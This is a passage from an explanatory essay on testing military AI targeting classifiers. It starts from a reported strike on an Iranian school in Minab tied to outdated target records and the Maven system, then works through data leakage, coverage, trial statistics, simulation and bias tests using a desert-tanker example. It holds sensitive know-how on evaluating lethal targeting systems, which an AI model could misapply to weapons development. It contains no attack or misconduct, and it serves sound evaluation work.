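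What went wrong inside the military is less certain, because nearly all the accounts come from unnamed officials. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a software tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Relying on such reports, US senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

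If these accounts are right, the presumption failed mainly at its last premise, because plenty of evidence showed that the building was a school but did not reach the people who needed it. The default had also become less reliable with age. If 1% of listed military sites turned civilian each year, a seven-year-old record would be right about 93% of the time, and about 68 of every 1,000 such records would be wrong. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours.

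Repeated review should catch such errors, but only if it brings in new information. If each review compares a fresh image with the old one and has an independent 80% chance of noticing a change, three reviews would leave less than one of the 68 errors on average. Three reviews of the same old image would leave all 68, and each would add a more recent date to the file. A fresh image could have helped in Minab, unlike with the farmers' trucks. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason for doubt.

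The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped work on updating it. A planner who finds no entry for a building may conclude that nothing protects it, which is another case of the closed-world assumption.

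People reportedly made the final decision. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. This is compatible with the story of the lost note, because the commanders may have known that much of their information was old without ever learning that this building was a school.

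The software involved was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven as combining satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposing which unit should strike a target and how. By that description, Maven was a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

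Accounts differ on Maven's part in the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years, and Albergotti thought AI would probably have avoided the error. By September, according to the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, Bloomberg had reported that Pentagon investigators found that faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on Maven all contributed. The French headline goes further and names Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, which a list of contributing causes does not support. Palantir responded, in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

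Both the reported finding and the denial could be true, because software can meet its specification by correctly displaying a wrong record, and people can still rely on it too much. Nobody has published what Maven displayed for this building, whether it proposed the site or took it from the existing list, or what the reviewers did with it. For now, the outdated record is the best-supported cause, and the evidence that Maven contributed is a press report about an unpublished document.

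Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. Analysts normally fully review the images and other intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered such a review for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the review. Central Command received that investigation's findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

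## How much testing is enough

A change in conditions does less harm if testers have already tried the system under the new ones. They can't try everything, so they have to decide which conditions to cover, how many trials to run in each, and how far to trust a simulator for the rest. Even a very large test can be misleading if the test pictures are poorly chosen.

### Random test sets

Developers often shuffle their labelled pictures, train the model on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. This test shows whether the model has merely memorised individual pictures, but it does not reveal faults in the collection, such as the dirt under the army's trucks or the mislabelled forestry trucks, because shuffling spreads those faults across both parts.

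Video makes the problem worse. A drone that films a truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 nearly identical pictures. A random 80/20 split puts about 240 of them into training and 60 into the test, so the model is tested on near copies of pictures it was trained on.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. It was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from the two places that supplied the training images, but 22.8% on images from three other places. Some of that drop occurred because the new places were more cluttered, which made the images harder. When Shaya blanked out everything around the vehicles in both training and test images, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%, so misleading backgrounds explain only part of the loss.

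Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found a similar gap in detecting people in thermal drone images. The images came in 39 blocks, each apparently from one recording session, and the published split put frames from every block into both the training and test sets. A small detector found 32.7% of people on that split, but 12.3% when the researchers held out whole blocks for testing. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen one of the detector's settings using images that were also in the test set. In their copy of a second collection, 66 of the 103 published test images were exact duplicates of training images.

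The gap between random and grouped splits is sometimes small. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared random splits with splits that kept each scene together. The average chance that a model ranked a changed patch of ground above an unchanged one was 0.913 for random splits and 0.903 for grouped ones. Nobody can tell in advance whether the gap will be large, so a tester has to run both kinds of split.

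### Splitting by place, time and sensor

The usual remedy is to keep whole groups of pictures out of training. For the truck classifier, the test pictures would come from roads, months and cameras with no pictures in the training set.

Testing on later pictures is not enough if they show the same places as the training pictures. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a model that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting on them. Its score for surface colour, where higher is better, was 17.65 decibels on a random split, 17.28 on later frames from the same scenes and 16.16 on new scenes. The later frames revealed only about a quarter of the drop seen on new scenes. A munition trained on a road in June and tested there in August has the same problem, because it passes the same barns and bends.

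Score thresholds, like models, need testing at new locations. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold to meet a target for false alarms at one location. At new locations, the same threshold produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as the target allowed. Engineers who chose the truck's 0.85 threshold on one road would therefore have to check it on others.

Splitting training and test data by place can also make a test too strict. A camera that guards one stretch of fence will never see another, so a test at a new site would understate its accuracy. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) cites research which found that such splits grossly underestimate a map's accuracy when the map covers the region the samples came from. The test should differ from the training data as much as the conditions of use will, and for a weapon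 sent abroad that difference is large.

Even when a dataset is carefully split into training and test sets, both sets share biases from how the data was collected. The same annotators followed the same instructions, and the same friendly vehicles may have stood in for enemy ones. A second team can avoid this by collecting its own images and basing its labels on other evidence, such as a record of who owned each truck.

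### Keeping the test from the developer

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, wrote a short guide for people who evaluate military machine-learning models. The guide recommends that a separate evaluator test each model on data the developer has never seen. Test data are no longer unseen once the developer receives them, even if only to measure the model. The evaluator can instead send pictures without labels and score the answers, or have the developer hand over the model. Only handing over the model keeps the pictures secret for another test.

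Scores alone can also reveal too much to a developer. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and the evaluator scores each on the same 1,000 pictures. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 92% by luck. The developer can then deliver that version with a better report, even though it is no more accurate than the others. The laboratory therefore advises evaluators to vary the test set between rounds.

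Evaluators can also limit their own discretion. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a test of software that finds waves beneath the sea surface in satellite radar images. The researchers sealed a final test set, fixed the share of positive images in it at 5%, and committed to a scoring program before they saw any results. Fixing that share also matters for targeting, because precision depends on how common positives are.

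### Changed samples and changed distributions

MIT Lincoln Laboratory distinguishes two reasons why a model can pass a well-guarded test and still fail in the field. Sample uncertainty concerns small changes to individual inputs, such as blur, sensor noise or deliberate alteration. Distribution uncertainty means that the mix of inputs in the field may differ from what the designers assumed, for example because the enemy has a new vehicle.

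To test for sample uncertainty, an evaluator changes existing pictures by measured amounts and plots performance against the size of the change, which the laboratory calls a robustness curve. A truck classifier's sensitivity might fall from 90% to 88% with slight blur and to 60% with twice as much. The laboratory wants evaluators to report results for both random changes and the most damaging ones they can find. It also prefers real disturbances where possible, because it is hard to tell how much road dust a given amount of digital noise represents.

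Distribution uncertainty calls for new data. Evaluators have to use intelligence reports and expert knowledge to choose plausible alternatives, such as another sensor or a different threat. They can also plot a curve for these tests, with a statistical distance between the old and new data on the horizontal axis. That distance is harder to interpret than an amount of blur, because a model may still work after a large change in brightness but fail after a small change in the shape of a truck's cab.

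Ordinary sampling error is a separate matter. It shrinks as the test set grows, but more summer pictures still reveal nothing about snow.

### Covering the operating envelope

The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. It lists weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that these could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations.

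Testing every combination is impractical even for a much smaller problem. Ten factors with four levels each, such as four kinds of light and four kinds of ground, give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years.

Experimental design can reduce the number of tests with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any few factors at a time. If ten factors have four levels each, any two of them have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. One test can show only one of these, so covering every pair of levels needs at least 16 tests. The number stays low because each test covers a combination for all 45 pairs of factors at once. Sixteen tests are enough for up to five four-level factors, and ten factors need somewhat more.

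Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that needs three conditions together, such as a classifier that fails only when a truck is under netting, at dusk, on wet asphalt. Ten factors with four settings each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations, for 7,680 in all. One test covers 120 of these, so 16 tests cover at most 1,920, or a quarter. Covering all of them would take at least 64 tests.

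In ordinary software, such faults are common enough to matter. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures in a web server and a pair of values another 30%, leaving about 30% caused by larger combinations. The US standards agency NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors. Conventional test suites often don't cover all combinations of that size. One spacecraft suite in NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* covered 94% of pairs but only 54% of five-way combinations.

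This record is weaker evidence for learned models. An image classifier may react to a pattern of shadows that matches no combination on the testers' list. It may also fail only some of the time. If it misses one truck in five under a certain combination, a single trial of that combination has an 80% chance of passing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers typically add random sampling to covering arrays, but random sampling still leaves out any factor that nobody thought to vary.

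Coverage can also compare training with use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a simple measure:

Training gap = (combinations met in use but absent from training) / (all combinations met in use)

One of Shaya's experiments shows why missing combinations matter. The network had training images of all 40 vehicle types from a radar looking down at 15 degrees, but of only 30 types at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, it was right 68.6% of the time for those 30 types and 9.0% for the other ten, and it mistook most images of the ten for one of the 30. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4%. Adding 60-degree images for only some types had made the others harder to recognise. An evaluator with the developer's training records could find such a gap before running any trials.

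The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests and saving expensive ones for conditions where the outcome is uncertain. This is an efficient way to find the edge of the operating envelope. However, the error rate in the later tests is a poor guide to the error rate in use, because the testers chose those tests for their difficulty.

### The arithmetic of error-free trials

To estimate an error rate, testers need many trials that resemble real use. Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, it gets each trial right with probability 1 − p and all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

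(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

To get an upper confidence limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to reach the same limit.

The truck munition needed a false alarm rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision on its road. To show that it meets this rate, testers would have to present it with 3,000 civilian vehicles and see no false alarms. Military vehicles do not count towards that total, because tests on them only measure how often the system misses a target.

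A test that requires 3,000 trials without a false alarm is hard to pass. A system whose true rate of false alarms is 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. But the test no longer offers protection if a developer may repeat it with fresh pictures until the system passes. After 14 attempts, a system with a rate of 0.1% is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

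Each subgroup needs its own trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 civilian vehicles stood on snow, the limit on the error rate for snow is 3 / 60, or 5%. Establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of ten conditions would take about 30,000 trials. Testers can run fewer if they assume that the error rate is similar across conditions, but the trials are often meant to check that assumption.

### Frames from the same flight

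The formula counts independent trials, but frames from one flight are not independent because they share the same light, camera and vehicles. Suppose testers collect 100 frames on each of 30 flights, or 3,000 in total. Let r be the correlation between errors in two frames from the same flight. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if all the frames from a flight are right or wrong together.

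If each frame's result has variance v, the sum of m independent results has variance m × v. Correlation adds r × v for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of frames, which gives

m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The variance is larger by the factor in brackets, so N frames are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent trials. With N = 3,000, m = 100 and r = 0.5, that is 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 5% instead of 0.1%.

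More frames from the same flights would barely help. Even a million frames from 30 flights would count as at most 30 / 0.5 = 60 independent trials. To reach 3,000, the testers would need about 1,500 flights.

Testers cannot estimate r from an error-free test, because there are no errors to compare. A cautious tester would then count each flight as one trial. Thirty flights without an error give an upper limit of roughly 10% on the chance that a flight contains an error.

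Correlated test cases can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Venkat and Anjali chose their detector's settings without using test images, and it then found 10.4% of 12,312 labelled people. They calculated the uncertainty by recording block and got a 95% interval from 6.6% to 15.1%. Treating each person as an independent trial would have given an interval from about 9.9% to 10.9%. The 12,312 people therefore provided only about as much evidence as 200 independent trials.

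### Simulation and synthetic data

Simulators let testers try situations that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to stage. According to the guidebook, simulations that run faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review for the US Air Force, said fielded models would certainly meet conditions absent from their training data. It recommended synthetic data and digital twins (detailed computer models of particular real systems) where real data are scarce.

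A simulator contains its designer's assumptions. For example, a rule might treat an aircraft as hostile if it doesn't answer an IFF challenge. If the programmer gives every friendly aircraft a working transponder, the rule will be right in all of a million simulated encounters. The formula above then puts the error rate below 3 in a million, but only for the simulated world. With the 1% failure rate and the traffic in the earlier IFF example, the same rule was right 9% of the time.

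To validate a simulator, testers run it and the real system under the same conditions and compare the results. According to the guidebook, the spread of the results should match as well as the average. If either differs, engineers correct the simulator and repeat the earlier simulated tests. The comparison is much more convincing if nobody has already used the real system's results to adjust the simulator.

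Live tests are often too few to validate a low error rate. Suppose a simulator predicts a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 100 independent live trials produce no false alarms. This result is consistent with the prediction, but also with a rate of 3%, so the 0.1% figure still depends on the simulator alone.

Synthetic images raise the same problem. SAMPLE, a public collection, pairs real radar images of military vehicles with simulated ones. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models trained on Full* (2022) notes that the simulations used digital models of the actual vehicles the radar had measured. It also calls the alignment between real and simulated images unrealistic, because it requires a pair of images of the same target from the same angle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds that the images cover only directions from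 10 to 80 degrees around each vehicle, less than a quarter of a full circle. Good results on SAMPLE show that simulation can work when its designers know the vehicle in detail, but an army may know an enemy's new launcher only from a few photographs.

Testers can combine sources of test data that differ in realism. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. The sources include deliberately blurred video, video-game scenes, combat footage and flights by drones with better and worse cameras. In one test, a map of the errors showed that most missed or misplaced objects were near the edges of the picture. A cheap test can find a weakness like that, and a few live flights can then confirm it. Testers have a harder time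 judging how much a thousand video-game scenes reveal about the error rate in combat, and Seif and colleagues call for methods to work this out.

### Reweighting old results

When conditions change, testers may be able to reuse old results by giving some of them more weight. Suppose a detector had a false alarm rate of 1% in 900 trials in clear weather and 10% in 100 trials in fog. Its overall rate was 1.9%. If half of all future encounters will be in fog, the expected rate is

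0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The new estimate is less certain because half of it now depends on 100 trials. The 1,000 trials give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for weighted samples.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, applied this idea to self-driving cars, because traffic is never quite the same in two road tests. A neural network summarised each traffic scene as 64 numbers, and a second model used them to predict which of two periods the scene came from. Where the predictions succeeded, the mix of scenes had changed, so the researchers adjusted the weights of those scenes. They used one period's results to estimate how often the same driving software would cause an uncomfortable ride in two later periods. The estimates differed from the measured rates by 0.96%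 and 0.50% of those rates.

These small errors depended on small changes in the data. The second model distinguished one week from another in the same region with only 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 66.5% for two regions in the same week. The researchers treat anything above about 60% as too large a difference for their local correction, so by their own standard the method does not extend from one region to another.

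Reweighting requires every kind of scene in the new conditions to appear in the old data. If no trials were run in snow, reweighting can't make up for their absence. Each kind of scene must also lead to the same results on average as before, which was no longer true once farmers had bought the army's old trucks.

Both requirements may fail in combat, because an enemy has reason to create scenes that the testers never recorded and to change what familiar scenes mean. Lu and colleagues also needed recordings from the later periods to calculate their weights, and an army has none before a war starts. It could collect them in the first weeks and correct for weather and traffic, but the enemy may have changed its behaviour by the time the estimate is ready.

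## Tests for bias in the trained model

Testers who report only an average score can miss bias in a model, even if their test set is large and carefully split. Several kinds of test can reveal bias that an average hides, but each misses faults that another would catch.

Suppose a classifier sorts drone pictures of vehicles into military and civilian. Testers run it on 10,000 pictures, half from each class, and it gets 96% right. They don't know that it usually fails on civilian water tankers in the desert, or that it does so because nearly every tank-bodied truck in its desert training pictures was an army fuel truck, while the civilian tankers in its training set were in towns.

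### Breaking down the average

The simplest test changes neither the pictures nor the model. Testers sort the results they already have by vehicle type and condition, and work out an error rate for each group. The classifier made 400 errors, half of them on civilian vehicles:

| Civilian vehicles | Pictures | Marked as military | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tankers in the desert | 50 | 40 | 80% |
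| Water tankers elsewhere | 450 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Other vehicles in the desert | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Other vehicles elsewhere | 3,550 | 120 | 3.4% |
| All | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |

If the classifier had identified every desert tanker correctly, its overall accuracy would have risen only to 96.4%. Sorting the results by vehicle type or terrain alone shows a fairly mild problem, with a false alarm rate of 10% for all tankers and 7% for all civilian vehicles in the desert. The 80% rate for desert tankers appears only when testers combine the two factors. In a desert district where tankers make up 30% of civilian traffic, the overall false alarm rate would be about 26%.

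Very small groups can also mislead testers, by suggesting bias where there is none. Ten civilian vehicle types, nine kinds of scene and four seasons make 360 groups, with about 14 pictures in each. Even if the true false alarm rate were 4% everywhere, about six groups would have three or more errors by luck, an apparent rate above 20%. Testers therefore need new pictures to confirm a suspicious result, although 40 errors in 50 pictures is far too many to be luck.

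Sorting results by how far the test images are from the training data also helps. Shaya trained radar classifiers on a fixed number of images, varying how steeply the radar looked down. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

A breakdown shows where a classifier fails but not why. Testers can also only break down results by the attributes they recorded. If the testers had noted the scene but not the vehicle type, they could not have calculated the 80%.

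### Changing one irrelevant feature

Testers can look for a cause of bias by changing one feature that should not matter, such as the background, clothing or paint, and comparing the model's outputs before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) explains that a tester can spot an error this way without knowing the correct output for either input. If a classifier labels the same truck civilian when it is painted white and military when it is painted grey, one of the labels must be wrong.

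In the tanker case, the testers cut out the 440 tankers that the classifier labeled correctly outside the desert and paste them onto sand. The classifier now labels 330 of them as military. Pasting can leave traces that affect the result, so the testers also paste the tankers onto a different town street, and only nine labels change. Repainting the tankers in their original pictures changes 12 labels. The background is therefore the main cause of the errors, and testers who had changed only the paint would have passed the classifier.

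A paired test misses any mistake the classifier makes on both versions of an image. For example, a classifier that marked tankers as military on every background would give consistent answers and pass.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, ran such a test on a detector that finds harbour seals in drone pictures from Alaska. They pasted the seals from 44 pictures into 15 artificial settings each, and the detector lost them in 42 of the 660 new pictures, or 6.4%. This average does not show the large differences between settings. The detector lost the seals in 32% of the beach scenes but in almost none of the desert or city scenes. In some settings it also marked clouds or studio equipment as seals, and a tester counting only lost seals would have missed these errors.

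Backgrounds matter in infrared images too, because warm pavement and vehicles can look like a person at low resolution. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) swapped the backgrounds behind people in infrared drone images, and the detector's confidence moved in the direction they had predicted.

Researchers can measure this kind of reliance most clearly when they plant the bias themselves. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a classifier trained on MSTAR radar images in which the researchers had added a different noise pattern to the ground for each type of vehicle. The classifier scored 99.86% on test images with the same noise and 82.18% on clean ones.

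### Removing the vehicle

In an object-removal test, testers erase the vehicle from the image and fill the gap with plausible ground. If the model still detects a vehicle, it is reacting to something else, such as wheel tracks or a nearby depot.

When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues erased the seals from their 44 pictures, the detections disappeared in 36. They also tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector marked 10 of those boats as seals. A similar replacement test could reveal which harmless objects a targeting system confuses with targets.

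Testers have to decide how much the results for other objects in the scene may change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests vehicles that share sensor data, warns that requiring these results to stay identical produces many false alarms, because the bounding boxes around those objects shift slightly.

A removal test can miss a classifier's reliance on the background, as it does with the desert tankers. When the testers erase the tanker from the 40 pictures that the classifier got wrong, the detection disappears in 39 of them. The classifier still has the fault, but the test doesn't reveal it because the classifier reacts to sand only when there is a truck on it.

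Shaya used a harsher version, blanking out the vehicles and training new networks on what was left. On 40 types of civilian vehicle, such a network named the type correctly in 63.3% of images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On MSTAR, the figure was 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The position of the blanked square could account for some of this, but a network given only the position was right 5.2% of the time on the civilian vehicles. In places absent from the training data, accuracy from background alone fell to 6.9%.

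The same test revealed a difference between two models that had scored similarly on the full images of civilian vehicles. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on radar images, scored 91.3% on those images, and a network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 90.8%. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 67.5% and the other network 63.3%. Shaya concludes that the radar model relies more on the background.

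These figures come from networks trained without the vehicle, so they measure how much a model could learn from the background, not how much a finished classifier uses it. An older MSTAR experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested a finished classifier and found that its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the ground around the vehicles was removed. Some of that drop may have occurred because the classifier had never seen a vehicle on a blank background. A network that Shaya trained on the vehicles alone got 98.5% right. Filling the blank area with realistic ground avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the quality of the edit.

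### Searching for failures

An automated search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook recommends tools that look for regions where a model's output changes rapidly. In a simulator, such a tool could vary the sun, dust and camera height, record each score, and then test more scenes close to those that scored near the 0.85 threshold. This would gradually map the boundary between "military" and "civilian". According to the guidebook, the simulation needs to be sufficiently representative.

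The search would probably expose the tanker fault if it could change asphalt to sand, because the model's answer would flip as the background changed. If it only varied the light and dust within the desert, it might find nothing, because tankers that score 0.95 in every desert scene are far from the decision boundary. The model looks stable there even though it is wrong.

Detecting a stable error requires either the correct answer or a rule about which changes should not affect the model's answer. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses such a rule. An optimiser searches for combinations of image changes that break the rule, because there are too many combinations to try them all.

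Image generators can supply scenes that would be hard to photograph. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) produced 5,453 artificial aerial pictures covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. They tested nine vehicle detectors, made by training each of three designs on each of three collections of real pictures. All nine scored more than a percentage point below their own average in urban scenes, seven did so in industrial scenes, and two did so in deserts.

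The researchers then added a few thousand real pictures of the weak scenes to the training data. Eight of the nine detectors improved, by up to 13 points on a standard detection score. In a comparison on one of the collections, adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures instead made two of the three designs worse in most scenes. This is good evidence that the diagnosis identified useful training data, but the reported gains were measured on the artificial pictures, so they are weaker evidence about performance in real cities and deserts.

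People also need to check generated pictures. Two AI models proposed boxes around the vehicles, and human reviewers approved only 58.5% of the boxes. Panev and colleagues mainly compared types of scene, so their method might flag the desert in the tanker case but not the tankers.

Adversarial testing looks for changes an enemy could make to mislead the model. Testers might alter pictures digitally or put real objects in front of the sensor, then measure how large a change it takes to alter the model's answer. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that a security team may check the software for familiar weaknesses without checking whether altered sensor data could fool the model. Adversarial testing does check for this, but it is a poor test for ordinary bias, because a model could resist every alteration the testers try and still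 wrongly mark an unaltered picture of a tanker in the desert as military.

### Calibration by subgroup

If a classifier marks 5,000 pictures as military and 4,800 of them are, its precision is 96%. If its average score for those pictures is 0.96, it looks well calibrated. A subgroup test compares precision with average score within one group at a time.

When testing calibration, testers should group pictures by features that are available before anyone knows whether a truck is military or civilian, such as all tank-bodied trucks in the desert. If they test on civilian tankers alone, every "military" label is wrong by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would look overconfident.

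Say this group contains 150 army fuel trucks and the 50 civilian tankers. The classifier marks 147 of the army trucks and 40 of the civilian tankers as military, with an average score of 0.95. Only 147 of those 187 marks are right, or 79%, so the scores are about 16 percentage points too high. In a district with equal numbers of army fuel trucks and civilian tankers, only 55% of the same classifier's military marks would be right.

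A calibration test can show that a score threshold is unsafe for a particular group, but it does not show that the model can tell members of that group apart. Even a perfectly calibrated score could not do this for the old army trucks that farmers had bought.

A new type of civilian truck is an especially hard case. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary photographs. They trained models on some members of a broad category and tested them on others, for example training on cars and aeroplanes as "vehicles" and testing on ships. On one set of man-made objects, a standard network's accuracy fell from 84% to 45% for the unfamiliar types, while its average confidence fell only from 88% to 72%.

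Su and colleagues added blur, noise and similar faults to pictures until accuracy fell as much as it had for unfamiliar types. Confidence dropped by about 17 points on average for the damaged pictures, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar types. A tester who checked calibration only on blurred and noisy pictures would therefore expect confidence to drop more than it does when a new type of truck appears. Adjusting the scores on familiar types narrowed the calibration gap but did not close it.

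Calibration also depends on what testers count as a correct detection. They usually divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, and count the detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. If a person's true box is 4 by 12 pixels, a predicted box of the same size that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically shares 22 of the 74 pixels covered, or 0.30. Testers would count this detection as wrong, although the box is clearly on the person.

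Zhang and Su compared the overlap rule with one based on the distance between the boxes. In their infrared images, 83.8% of the detections that failed the overlap rule passed the distance rule, counting only detections with no other person nearby to confuse the match. A tester who used the overlap rule could conclude that a detector is badly calibrated for distant people when much of the apparent error comes from the rule.

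### Inspecting what the model used

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the model's answer, usually as a heat map. For the wrongly marked tankers, a map that highlights the sand would suggest that the model relies on the background. The method works best when a misleading clue occupies a specific part of the picture. A map that highlights the truck cannot by itself show whether the model used its shape or its colour.

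Researchers can test the maps by planting misleading clues in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a small patch as a misleading clue to one class of picture. As the patch became more common in the training data, a growing share of the most influential pixels fell inside it. This is encouraging, but a patch is much easier to locate than a texture that covers a whole desert.

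A single map can also miss a clue that the model regularly uses. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combining maps from many pictures reveals clues that occur in only a small fraction of them. Someone still has to recognise the clue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that models can infer a patient's sex from chest X-rays in which people see no sign of it. Radar images may pose a similar problem, because few people can judge by eye whether a patch of ground is unusual.

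Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, set a harder task, using small collections of faces, tissue samples and simple shapes in which a misleading clue almost always went with one class. They used software that clusters heat maps to find the pictures that broke the pattern. The software performed poorly when the clue was complex or the exceptions were very rare. In most of the collections, the smallest group had only eight training pictures and two for checking the model, so a single picture could change the measured accuracy for that group by 50 percentage points.

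A heat map is therefore a reason to run another test. If it highlights the sand, testers can replace the sand and see whether the model's output changes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) alters the regions its maps identify and measures the effect on the model's performance.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends what it calls cognitive instrumentation, which means recording sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. If the system wrongly labeled a tanker in the desert as military, the log might show a sharp image, a box correctly placed around the tanker, a score of 0.95 for "military" and a rule layer that applied its threshold correctly. Engineers would then know to repair the classifier rather than the camera or the rules. The log would not explain why the classifier produced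 that score, and the guidebook notes that AI components may need separate explanation tools.

### Subgroups nobody thought of

A common objection to these tests is that testers can check only the groups they think of. Nobody would have calculated an error rate for water tankers in the desert without a reason to suspect that the model made errors on them.

Slice discovery can partly make up for missing labels. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists, and looks for clusters with many errors. A person or a language model then describes what the pictures in a cluster have in common. In the tanker case, the software could group the 40 pictures the model got wrong even if nobody had recorded the vehicle type or the scene.

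*CB-SLICE* (2026) tested one such method on collections with known biases, including Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. The researchers checked how many of the ten most typical pictures in each cluster belonged to the known group. Their method beat an older one by up to 65 percentage points on Waterbirds, and the two did equally well in one other test. Because methods can differ this much, an army could not assume that the tool it bought would find the tankers.

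A contractor may refuse to hand over its model or training data. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output probabilities. It generates pictures that the model confidently assigns to a class, then lists what those pictures have in common. For the waterbird class, it found "water", which was the known bias.

The benchmarks for slice discovery have faults. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined 886 public test settings with groups on which the model was supposed to do badly, and found that it did better than average on a number of them. Most slice discovery methods were also built for models that classify whole pictures. According to *VISLIX* (2025), they suit object detectors poorly, because both the object and its surroundings matter in detection. The evidence that slice discovery works is therefore much better for ordinary photographs than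 for drone or radar images.

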